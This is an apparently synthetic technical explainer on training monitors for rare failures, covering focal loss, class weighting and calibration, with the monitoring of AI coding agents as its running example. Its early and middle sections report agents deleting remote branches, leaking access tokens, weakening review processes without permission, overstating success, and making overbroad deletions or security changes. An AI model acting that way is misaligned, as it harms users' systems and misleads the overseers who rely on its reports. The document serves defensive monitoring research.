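# Training monitors to catch rare failures in work an AI system usually does correctly

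## Why training on ordinary data produces a monitor that misses rare failures

A monitor is a model or person that checks another system's outputs or actions and can raise an alarm when something is dangerously wrong. Banks use monitors to check card payments, airport staff watch X-ray screens, and AI companies use language models to review the commands of coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and operate a computer for a user. A failure is an output or action that the monitor should flag.

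The usual way to build a monitor is to collect examples from ordinary use, have people label each one as safe or harmful, and train on them. If the system nearly always does its job, the collection will hold very few failures, though they do happen. Anthropic's internal incident log records its coding agents deleting remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempting migrations against a production database.

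How rare these failures are depends on what is counted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening review processes without permission in 1.9% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, and severe overstatement of success in 1.8%. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported a far lower rate of alerts at OpenAI, which monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. The number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of failures, though, because it leaves out any that the monitor missed.

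### Ten thousand actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 5 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of checked items that are failures, is 0.05%. A monitor that approves every action is useless because it misses all 5 harmful ones, but it is right 9,995 times, so its accuracy is 99.95%.

Two other measures reveal the problem. The miss rate is the share of failures that the monitor lets through, here 100%. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, here zero. Most monitors produce a score between 0 and 1 and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A designer can lower the miss rate by lowering the threshold, but this usually raises the false alarm rate.

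Standard learning methods do learn to approve everything. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, described how C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, often prunes the tree down to a single node that puts every example in the common class when all other classes are rare. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026) describes the same problem in monitors for drones and other software-controlled machines, where a predictor can be highly accurate overall and still fail to detect the critical unsafe states.

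### Where the training loss sits

Neural networks train on a loss, usually cross-entropy, rather than directly on accuracy. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the monitor gives an action a score p, its estimated probability of failure, the loss is −ln(p) when the action is a failure and −ln(1 − p) when it is safe.

Suppose a monitor partway through training assigns a failure probability of 0.01 to each of the 9,995 safe actions and 0.1 to each of the 5 failures. Each safe action adds −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, to the loss. Each failure adds −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, which is about 230 times as much. But the safe actions together add about 100, compared with about 11.5 for the failures, so about nine tenths of the loss comes from actions the monitor already gets right.

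A monitor that ignores the action and gives all 10,000 the same score, 0.0005, has a total loss of about 43, less than half that of the first monitor. Yet the first monitor scored every failure above every safe action, and a threshold of 0.05 would have caught all five failures with no false alarms. The constant monitor cannot tell failures from safe actions. It is still perfectly calibrated, meaning that its scores match real frequencies, because exactly 5 of the 10,000 actions it scores at 0.0005 are failures.

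Under cross-entropy, each example pushes on the model's output (before its conversion into a probability) with a force equal to the gap between the label and the score. The 9,995 safe actions each have a gap of 0.01, so together they push the output down with a force of about 100. The five failures each have a gap of 0.9, so together they push it up with a force of 4.5. For any feature that safe and harmful actions share, the downward push is stronger. Training can still raise the failures' scores afterwards if the model finds features that distinguish them, but it has only five examples to learn from.

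### Precision falls with the base rate

People who answer alarms care about precision, the share of alarms that are real failures. Bayes' rule gives it. The probability of a failure given an alarm is the probability of a failure and an alarm together, divided by the probability of any alarm at all:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose that the monitor catches four of the five failures, a recall of 80%, and flags 1% of the harmless actions. It raises 4 true alarms and about 100 false ones, and its precision is just under 4%. The same monitor looks very different on a test set with more failures in it:

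| Base rate | Failures caught per 10,000 items | False alarms per 10,000 items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 50 | 98.8% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 80.8% |
| 0.5% | 40 | about 100 | 28.7% |
| 0.05% | 4 | about 100 | 3.8% |

Recall and false alarm rate are identical in all four rows, so a developer who tests on a half-and-half mix and reports only precision will find much lower precision in use. For half the alarms to be real at a base rate of 0.05%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.04%, or four false alarms among 9,995 harmless actions.

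### Setting the threshold by cost

How many false alarms are worth one caught failure is a question about costs. If an action has probability p of being a failure, approving it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of letting a failure through. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

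A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 199 times as bad, the threshold should drop to 1/200, or 0.005, and most alarms will be false even when the monitor works as it should. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank can rationally refuse even though it is most likely legitimate.

The rule treats the scores as true probabilities, so it can fail when they are wrong. At a threshold of 0.005, the monitor that scored safe actions at 0.01 and failures at 0.1 would flag all 10,000 actions. Lucas Parra and his co-authors showed that, given enough data, thresholding fitted probabilities is optimal when the model can represent the true probabilities; they treat the case where it cannot as a separate problem. Elkan advised finding the threshold by experiment for one family of models that rank examples well but produce extreme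 probabilities.

A monitor's scores also shift when a developer changes the mix of training examples. Suppose a monitor trained on a set that was half failures gives an action a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. To adjust the score for the agent's real work, the developer multiplies those odds by the real ratio of failures to safe actions, 5 to 9,995. The resulting probability of failure is about 0.45%, slightly too low for an alarm under the cost rule above. Elkan proved the general form of this correction, assuming that only the base rate has changed and that failures and safe actions each look as they did before.

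Elkan also worked out the reverse operation. A learner with a built-in threshold of 0.5 can behave as if its threshold were 0.005 if the developer keeps only one in every 199 safe examples, or about 50 in the running example. He advised against this for the decision trees and Bayesian classifiers of the time, and preferred to train on the unaltered data and apply the costs afterwards.

### A small share of failures and a small number of them

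If only five of 10,000 actions are failures, then failures are both a small share of the data and few in number, and these two problems have different remedies. Collecting another 90,000 safe actions and no new failures would cut the share tenfold, while deleting 9,000 of the original safe actions would raise it roughly tenfold. In both cases, the monitor would still have only five failures to learn from.

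Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, studied logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Wang proved that when events are rare, the variance of the fitted weights is inversely proportional to the number of events, not the total number of observations. In a simulation, Wang increased the data from 1,000 observations to a million, while the average number of events rose from 20 to 160. The squared error of the fitted slope fell about ninefold, close to the eightfold growth in events and far less than the thousandfold growth in data.

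A training set can therefore leave out most of the safe examples. In another of Wang's simulations, with 100,000 observations and about 0.4% events, a model trained on all the events and somewhat more than a tenth of the non-events did almost as well as one trained on everything. But cutting the non-events to roughly the number of events lost information. Repeating the events, a common way of balancing a training set, took more computation and could make the estimates worse. The proofs cover only logistic regression. Wang conjectured that the conclusions hold more widely, but a large language model that has already learned a good deal about dangerous commands may need fewer examples than a regression with no prior knowledge.

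Experiments on language models have not clearly separated the effect of a low share of failures in the training data from the effect of a low number. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained detectors of malicious command sequences on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that learned from those sets exceeded 0.75. But in a training set of a given size, a lower share of failures also means fewer of them. The methods also used no labels, so the result bears only indirectly on a monitor that learns from labelled failures. With the smaller of the two language models, the detectors did not exceed 0.75 even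 when trained on the balanced set.

Having few failures hampers testing as much as training. If a monitor's true miss rate is m, it has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all n failures in a test. This chance stays above 5% until m reaches about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a complication. If no events occur in n cases, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence, for n above 30. With only five failures, as in the running example, the exact limit is 45%, so a monitor that caught all five might still miss nearly half of future failures.

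To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, a developer has to test it on about 300 failures and see it catch every one. If failures occur naturally in five of every 10,000 actions, finding that many would take about 600,000 labelled actions. Breaking the results down by type of failure leaves even fewer examples in each group. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, left one benchmark out of such a breakdown because its smallest classes held only 6 to 16 failures, so a single failure would have moved a class's accuracy by several points.

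The same limit applies to false alarms, and therefore to precision. *The First Positive* describes a test that produced no false positives in 13,000 cases, but the condition it tests for is so rare that its precision could be anywhere between 1.7% and 100%.

### Failures on routine inputs

Some failures happen when the input is unusual, such as when a self-driving car meets a kind of vehicle it has never seen or a document contains a garbled page. A monitor can look for such inputs by measuring how far they are from the training data, and a developer can build this kind of monitor from safe examples alone.

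When an agent fails on a routine request, the request itself doesn't help the monitor spot the failure. Suppose thousands of users ask an agent to clean up a folder, and the agent does it properly every time except once, when it deletes a directory the user wanted to keep. That request was the same as all the others, so the only evidence of the failure is the command the agent chose. To recognise the command as wrong, the monitor has to work out what the user meant and which files matter.

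In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, which rejected every unusual image and accepted every ordinary one, and measured its recall, the share of an image classifier's errors that it caught. When the unusual images showed kinds of object that the classifier had never learned, so that every answer on them was wrong, the median recall was still below 0.93. It was lower for images that had been blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. Because the detector rejected every unusual image, all the errors it missed were on ordinary ones. The classifiers are small by present standards, but the argument does not depend on their size. The test also favored the detector, because unusual images made up a large part of it. When nearly all inputs are ordinary, a larger share of the errors will be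 on ordinary inputs.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects failures of this sort in agents that operate a computer. In one, an agent asked to set up a restricted account for remote login turned on password login for the whole machine. Such behaviour is hard to capture from natural requests, so the researchers searched for it by making small changes to the wording of ordinary tasks. They kept the requests realistic and harmless, ran the agent, and revised the wording up to ten times. On operating-system tasks where five runs of the original wording had produced no harm, up to 72.5% of their starting variations ended in harmful behaviour by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. Vague requests to clean up repeatedly led to overbroad deletions.

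An automatic judge produced that figure, and human annotators agreed with 79.5% of the positive verdicts they checked. Because the failures were found by deliberate search, the figure is also a poor guide to how often they occur in normal use. But the search does supply failures on requests that look ordinary, which can be used to train a monitor.

### Where a designer can act

The choice of examples comes first because it is the only choice that can add failures to the training data. Besides waiting for natural failures, developers can use adversarial data collection, in which they search for examples that the current monitor gets wrong and train on them. They can also write, insert or generate synthetic failures, but these may differ from the failures that occur in real use.

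Importance weighting and resampling both change how much each example counts in training. Importance weighting multiplies an example's loss by a chosen factor, while resampling repeats failures or drops harmless examples. Either can make five failures account for half of the training signal, but the training data still contains only five distinct failures.

Another option is to change the loss function. Focal loss, for instance, shrinks the penalty on examples the model already classifies confidently and correctly, so in the running example it would reduce the 100 units of loss from safe actions scored at 0.01.

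The threshold comes after training. Moving it trades misses against false alarms and cannot improve the ranking of actions that the monitor has learned.

Finally, the right threshold depends on what follows an alarm. The alarm may block the action, call a person, or pass the case to a better but more expensive check (a cascade). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, in which a reviewing model denied 7. The agent receives a reason with each denial. It continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. A false alarm does little harm to the user when the agent can find another route by itself, and under the cost rule, less harmful false alarms justify a lower threshold.

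## Focal loss in the RetinaNet object detector

In 2017, researchers at Facebook faced the same imbalance in object detection. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a photograph, such as cars, dogs and people, and labels them. The most accurate detectors of the time worked in two stages. The first stage picked out one or two thousand places likely to hold an object, which removed most of the background. The second classified those places, often training on a fixed ratio of one object to three background regions. One-stage detectors skipped the first stage and scored a dense grid of candidate boxes directly. They were simpler and often faster, but less accurate.

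*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) attributes the gap in accuracy between one-stage and two-stage detectors to the empty boxes. A one-stage detector scores about 100,000 boxes per image, and only a few contain an object. Most of the empty boxes are easy to classify, but there are so many that together they dominate the training loss. Lin and colleagues designed a new loss function to deal with this and tested it by building a one-stage detector, RetinaNet.

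### How the loss works

Let p_t be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For a failure this is the monitor's score p, and for a safe action it is 1 − p. Cross-entropy loss is then −log(p_t), and focal loss puts a factor in front of it:

FL(p_t) = −(1 − p_t)^γ log(p_t)

γ (gamma) is zero or larger and sets how quickly the loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer. At γ = 0, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 2, the loss is a hundredth of cross-entropy for an example with p_t = 0.9, but at least a quarter of cross-entropy for an example the model gets wrong.

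In their experiments, Lin and colleagues also weighted the two classes:

FL(p_t) = −α_t (1 − p_t)^γ log(p_t)

The weight α_t is α for objects (failures, for a monitor) and 1 − α for background (safe actions). It is the same for every example in a class, however easy or hard the example is.

In the running example, the 9,995 safe actions scored at 0.01 contributed about 100 to the cross-entropy loss, and the 5 failures scored at 0.1 contributed about 11.5. With γ = 2 and no class weights, focal loss multiplies each safe action's loss by 0.01², so the safe total falls to about 0.01. It multiplies each failure's loss by 0.9², so the failure total falls only to about 9.3, which is 99.9% of the focal loss.

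Cross-entropy also gave the useless monitor, which scored every action at 0.0005, a lower loss than the monitor that ranks the actions correctly. Focal loss reverses this, with a loss of about 38 for the useless monitor and 9.3 for the one that ranks correctly. Even the best possible constant score has a loss of 14.6. Focal loss also reduces the safe actions' downward push on the model's output from 100 to about 0.03, while the failures' upward push rises from 4.5 to about 5.5.

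### What the experiments found

Lin and colleagues measured average precision (AP) on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. AP is a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector's precision stays high as its recall rises.

Lin and colleagues first trained with plain cross-entropy, but training quickly diverged. A new classifier normally starts by giving every box a score of about 0.5, so 100,000 boxes, nearly all of them empty, each begin with a loss of 0.69. They then changed the constant term in the last layer to −log((1 − π)/π), with π = 0.01, so that every box started with a score of about 0.01. This change alone let the cross-entropy model reach 30.2 AP. It works with any loss function, adds no computation, and is just as easy to apply to a monitor.

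"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" also reports results for cross-entropy with class weights. Counting an object three times as heavily as an empty box (α = 0.75) raised AP to 31.1, but with heavier weights AP fell to 28.7 (α = 0.99) and 25.1 (α = 0.999). A common rule sets the weights by inverse class frequency. With about one object per thousand boxes, that rule gives an α of roughly 0.999, which did worse here than no weighting.

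Focal loss did better. For each γ, Lin and colleagues searched for the best α:

| γ | Best α | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 0.75 | 31.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 31.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 32.2 |

The best α falls as γ rises because both settings shift the balance between the classes. At γ = 0, easy empty boxes dominate the loss, so objects need extra weight. A larger γ removes most of the loss from those boxes. Objects are usually harder to classify, so they keep most of their loss and the extra weight is no longer necessary. At γ = 2, the best detector weighted each object only a third as heavily as an empty box, before the focal factor was applied. A developer who adds focal loss to a monitor that already weights failures heavily therefore has to search for both settings again.

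The main alternative at the time was hard example mining, which builds each training batch from the examples with the highest current loss and discards the easy ones. With a deeper network, Lin and colleagues' best version of it reached 32.8 AP, and a version that enforced a ratio of one object box to three empty boxes reached 31.1. Focal loss, which keeps every box in training but gives easy ones less weight, reached 36.0. The exact formula mattered little, since another loss that also shrank for well-classified examples came within 0.2 points of focal loss. After longer training on larger images, RetinaNet scored 39.1, ahead of the best earlier one-stage detector (33.2) and the best two-stage detector in the comparison (36.8).

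### Hard examples and rare examples

Objects filled a tiny share of RetinaNet's boxes, but the training set held about 115,000 images, so the detector still trained on a great many objects. Most monitors don't have that many failures to train on. Focal loss dealt with the objects' small share of the boxes, but if a monitor has only five failures to train on, changing γ won't add more.

Detectors have the same limit when some kinds of object are scarce. In *Equalized Focal Loss for Dense Long-Tailed Object Detection*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained RetinaNet on a dataset with 1,203 kinds of object. It scored 25.0 AP on kinds that appeared in more than 100 training images and 9.6 on kinds that appeared in 10 or fewer, even though the training procedure repeated images of the scarce kinds. Li and colleagues attributed the gap to using one γ for every kind, and gave scarce kinds a larger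 γ. But a larger γ also shrinks the loss on those kinds, so they added a second factor to restore it. A monitor trained on hundreds of overbroad deletions but only two leaked credentials could similarly catch the deletions and miss the leaks.

The focal factor depends only on p_t, so it reflects an example's difficulty but not its rarity. Suppose an agent deletes a scratch folder it created, and the monitor scores this harmless action 0.6. Under cross-entropy, the action adds as much to the loss as about 90 of the easy safe actions. Under focal loss with γ = 2, it adds as much as about 330,000 of them, and thirty such actions would outweigh all five failures.

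Lin and colleagues found that at γ = 2, a small fraction of the empty boxes produced the vast majority of the empty-box loss in their trained detector, while the spread of loss among objects hardly changed with γ. A similar focus on hard harmless actions can be useful for a monitor, because those actions cause false alarms. But a developer who adopts focal loss to catch more failures may find that much of the training goes into reducing false alarms instead. Kinds of failure missing from the training data contribute no loss at any γ.

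### Mislabelled failures

An example can also have a high loss because its label is wrong. Suppose annotators mislabel 0.1% of the safe actions as failures. That makes about 10 false "failures", twice the number of real ones. They look like the other safe actions, so the monitor scores them at 0.01. Because they are labeled as failures, p_t is also 0.01.

| | Cross-entropy loss | Focal loss (γ = 2) |
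|---|---|---|
| 9,985 correctly labelled safe actions | 100 | 0.01 |
| 5 real failures | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| 10 safe actions labelled as failures | 46 | 45 |
| Share of loss from label errors | 29% | 83% |

The monitor can reduce most of its loss only by learning to flag ten ordinary actions. Marking a real failure as safe also does damage. If the monitor correctly scores that failure at 0.9, focal loss pushes the score down as hard as it pushes up the 0.1 score of a correctly labeled failure.

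Statisticians often use robust losses, which reduce the influence of outliers. Lin and colleagues noted that focal loss does the opposite. RetinaNet's training provided some protection by ignoring boxes that overlapped an object only partly, where the right label was doubtful. Developers of monitors could likewise leave out actions on which their annotators disagree.

Data on rare failures may contain many mislabelled examples. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people judge 1,050 exchanges with language models. The two agreed on 92.6% of them, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that both marked the same 93 exchanges as harmful and disagreed on another 78. The disagreements are not necessarily errors, but they make up nearly half of the exchanges that either person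 called harmful.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) described the underlying conflict in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. Methods for imbalanced data favour high-loss examples, which are more likely to belong to the rare class, while methods for noisy labels favour low-loss examples, which are more likely to be labelled correctly. When data is both imbalanced and noisy, the loss alone is not enough to determine which examples to trust.

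Their solution was a small, carefully labelled validation set. At each training step, the algorithm gives more weight to the examples that would reduce the loss on this set, and none to those that would increase it. In one test, a network had to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, with 200 times as many 9s as 4s. Just ten clean, balanced images kept the rise in the error rate to about 2%, while standard reweighting and resampling did much worse.

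Ren and colleagues also tried label errors that resemble missed failures, relabelling 40% of the images in a ten-class dataset as a single background class. An ordinary network was right 59.5% of the time, while their method, given ten clean images per class, was right 86.7% of the time. But much of the gain came from the clean images. Stopping the ordinary network's training early and then fine-tuning it on the same clean images gave 85.2%. Training with the reweighting also takes about three times as long. In the running example, an easier first step would be to have a second person check all 15 actions labelled as failures.

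Wrong labels do not always harm training more with focal loss than with cross-entropy. *LiLAW* (2025), which proposes another reweighting method, tests both losses on a 100-class image dataset with half the labels wrong. Accuracy was about 75% with either loss. But the errors in that test were spread evenly over the classes, whereas when 0.1% of safe actions are mislabeled as failures, all the errors are in a class with only five real examples.

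### Focal loss and calibration

The cost rule for thresholds relies on calibrated scores, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether focal loss improves calibration.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) argued that focal loss reduces the overconfidence that large networks tend to have. Even after a network classifies its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1, which also makes it more confident in its mistakes on new data. With focal loss, pushing those probabilities closer to 1 barely lowers the loss. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, one network's calibration error fell from 4.4% with cross-entropy to 1.5% with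 focal loss at γ = 3. On a collection of newsgroup posts, it fell from 17.9% to 8.7%.

*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proved that a model which minimises focal loss perfectly still picks the most likely class but generally assigns it the wrong probability. With two classes, the model is always underconfident unless the true probability is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1. This pulls a monitor's scores towards 0.5, so safe actions look more dangerous than they are. If nothing distinguishes the 10,000 actions and each has a 0.0005 probability of failure, the score that minimises focal loss at γ = 2 is about 0.058, more than a hundred times the true probability.

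Charoenphakdee and colleagues also derived a correction. For a monitor with score p it is

true probability = h(p) / (h(p) + h(1 − p))

where h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v]

At γ = 2, this correction turns the score of 0.058 back into 0.0005. It doesn't change the ranking of actions and has no parameters to fit. The earlier threshold of 0.005 corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.12. Applying 0.005 directly to the uncorrected scores would flag any action with a true failure probability above roughly one in three million. If training also used α = 0.25, the developer has to multiply the corrected odds by 3 to undo the class weights.

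The two results are compatible because Mukhoti and colleagues tested networks that had overfitted limited data, while the proof describes a model that has reached the minimum of the expected loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggested that in practice the network's overconfidence and the underconfidence caused by focal loss can cancel out. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the γ with the lowest calibration error rose from 0 for a small network to 2 for a large one, and to 3 when the large one had a tenth of the data. Their correction made calibration worse for some networks on CIFAR-10 but helped on a larger dataset of house numbers. Across 30 further datasets, cross-entropy gave better calibration than uncorrected focal loss in most cases.

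Mukhoti and colleagues tested only one two-class dataset, a set of film reviews, and its results fit the proof. Focal loss at γ = 3 raised the calibration error from 7.4% to 16.1%. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data. The best constant for the focal-loss model was 0.5, which makes scores more extreme and so corrects underconfidence. After this step, the error was 1.8% with focal loss and 2.6% without it.

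A monitor also has two classes, but a monitor trained on five failures may be overconfident about them and far from the minimum that the formula assumes it has reached. The developer would have to check the scores on held-out data that contains real failures.

### Tests on text and safety classifiers

Developers of text classifiers often adopt focal loss without comparing it to other losses. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used it with γ = 2 and class weights to train detectors of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok. Comparisons have given mixed results. In preliminary experiments on finding toxic passages in Urdu text, *MUTEX* (2026) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 60.0% for cross-entropy with class weights and 59.4% for focal loss. That data was only mildly imbalanced, however, since 28% of the words belonged to toxic passages. Mishra and colleagues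 compared six ways of handling rare harmful responses and selected focal loss for only one of five classifiers. Developers have also tried other losses that weight examples unevenly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a softmax-weighted loss to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) report the result most favourable to focal loss in *Baszta*. They built a Polish classifier for five kinds of harmful text, combining focal loss with R-Drop, which penalises predictions that change when random parts of the network are switched off. On 520 adversarial prompts unlike most of the training data, its F1 averaged 0.633 over the five categories, compared with 0.505 when cross-entropy replaced both methods. Removing R-Drop alone lowered the average by only 0.02, which suggests that focal loss accounts for most of the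 improvement.

But the test set contained only four vulgar prompts. The F1 for that category fell from 0.40 to zero under cross-entropy, which accounts for 0.08 of the 0.128 drop in the average. The training data had a larger effect than the loss. When Górski and colleagues removed the synthetic examples, which they had written in the style of the adversarial prompts, the average fell to 0.472.

Górski and colleagues also found the underconfidence that the theory predicts. An earlier version of the classifier gave sexual content an average score of 0.78 on familiar data but 0.21 on the adversarial prompts, although it still ranked such content well above the rest. They attributed this to a high γ but ran no controlled test of that explanation. For the final classifier, refitting the temperatures and thresholds on some of the adversarial prompts raised the average F1 on the others from 0.49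 to 0.70. However, nearly all the adversarial prompts were about crime, and the new settings flagged every safe text as criminal. Refitting on data that included safe text reduced the false alarm rate to 5.5%, but F1 on the adversarial prompts fell back to 0.50.

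## Experiments on importance weighting in neural networks

Focal loss decides how much an example counts from how well the model already classifies it. Importance weighting fixes the factor in advance, from how common each kind of example is. Suppose a developer has examples that occur with frequencies p(x) but wants a model that does well on a target population with frequencies q(x). The developer multiplies the loss on each example by q(x)/p(x). The average over the training data then estimates the average loss in the target population, because p(x) cancels:

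Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × loss(x) = Σ q(x) × loss(x)

In class weighting, the simplest form of importance weighting, every example with the same label gets the same weight. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 actions and 50 failures, which is the running example's base rate of 0.05%. If the developer wants failures and safe actions to count equally overall, each failure gets a weight of 0.5/0.0005, or 1,000, and each safe action gets about 0.5. Only the ratio affects which model fits best, so the developer could instead give failures a weight of 1,999 and safe actions a weight of 1.

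A developer who chooses this target is in effect judging that missing a failure is about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The target does not describe the work the monitor will check, because no real agent fails half the time.

### The effect on an ideal classifier

Suppose an action has a true failure probability η and the developer weights failures by w. The average loss at score p is

−wη ln(p) − (1 − η) ln(1 − p)

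and it is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = w × η / (1 − η)

The weight multiplies the odds by w, which adds ln(w) to the log-odds. With a threshold of 0.5, the weighted monitor therefore flags every action whose true failure probability exceeds 1/(1 + w). For w = 199, this is 0.005, the threshold in the earlier cost example. Weighting does not change the ranking of actions, so the developer could get the same alarms by training without weights and lowering the threshold to 1/(1 + w).

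Importance weights have more effect when the model is too simple to match the true probabilities. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to data from a curve. The line can't match the curve everywhere, and the weights influence where the errors fall. But a large neural network can usually fit every training example, so there are no training errors for the weights to shift from some examples to others.

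### Effective sample size

Large weights also make training noisier. If the loss varies equally in both classes, a weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average over

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

examples, a number called the effective sample size. With 50 failures weighted at 1,999 and 99,950 safe actions weighted at 1, the weights sum to 199,900 and their squares to about 199.9 million. The effective sample size is about 200, out of 100,000 labelled actions.

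It is this small because the 50 failures supply half of the average, so only more failures would raise it much.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a bound on a network's test error that contains the same quantity. One term grows with the square root of (χ² + 1)/n, where n is the number of training examples and χ² measures how far the target frequencies depart from the training frequencies. For a half-and-half target, χ² + 1 is about 500, so that term is about as large with 100,000 examples as it would be with 200 if the frequencies matched. The theorem covers shifts in the inputs rather than the labels, so it only suggests that the same holds for class weights.

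### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs. They used 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10 and 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They then measured the share of images it labelled as dogs among test images of cats and dogs, images of eight other classes, and random noise.

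Early in training, the share of dogs followed the weights. By the end, there was no clear relationship between the two on any of the three kinds of image. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. (The 82% compares majority votes of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

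In another experiment, closer to the situation of someone training a monitor, Byrd and Lipton removed some examples of one class and weighted the loss to compensate. Removing the examples made the networks favour the more common class, and the weighting did not correct this.

The effect also faded when they flipped 5% of the labels, when they used a different optimiser, and when they switched from images to text. For text, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so a developer who fine-tunes a monitor in the usual way may well stop while the weights still affect its predictions.

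Byrd and Lipton counted predicted labels at a fixed threshold. They did not measure whether weighting improves the ranking of examples, which matters more for a monitor because its developer can change the threshold after training.

### Why the effect fades

A simple example is a monitor that reads a single feature x and is trained on one safe action at x = 0 and one failure at x = 1. It computes the log-odds of failure as a(x − b), where b is the boundary above which it raises an alarm and a is the steepness. Once the monitor classifies both actions correctly, training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by increasing a, without ever reaching a minimum.

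Call the log-odds in favour of the correct label the margin. For a confidently correct example, cross-entropy is close to e^(−margin), so the weighted loss is about

e^(−ab) + w e^(−a(1 − b))

and the best boundary for a given steepness is

b = 1/2 − ln(w) / (2a)

| Steepness a | Boundary with w = 1 | Boundary with w = 199 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.497 |

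At first, the weight moves the boundary well towards the safe action, so the monitor flags more. As the steepness grows, the boundary returns to the midpoint, as far as possible from both examples. With more features, the equivalent of the midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, whose position depends only on the examples nearest to it.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains the result differently. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies cannot move a maximum-margin boundary. By the same argument, the effect of repeating failures in the training set should fade too, but dropping safe examples can move the boundary by changing which examples are nearest to it.

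This account fits what Byrd and Lipton found when they changed the training procedure. Early stopping preserves the effect of weighting because it ends training while the boundary is still off centre. L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters and so limits the steepness, restored part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters, restored none. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect in a deeper network, but they could not establish why. They objected to relying on L2 regularization because the effective strength of a class weight would then depend on a penalty that the developer chose for other reasons.

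Xu and colleagues proved that a linear model trained on data it can separate approaches the maximum-margin boundary for any bounded weights. The remaining distance shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log(t) after t steps. Training approaches the boundary faster when the weights favour the examples nearest to it. For neural networks, they proved a similar result about the size of the margin under very weak regularization.

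If a linear model cannot separate some of the data, the importance weights permanently affect how it fits that part. This can also happen to a large monitor if its training set contains identical commands with opposite labels, because no model can classify both correctly. Xu and colleagues agreed that early stopping and strong regularization keep the importance weights effective, but warned that both methods also change the margin and so may not improve accuracy on new data.

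### Other losses and offsets

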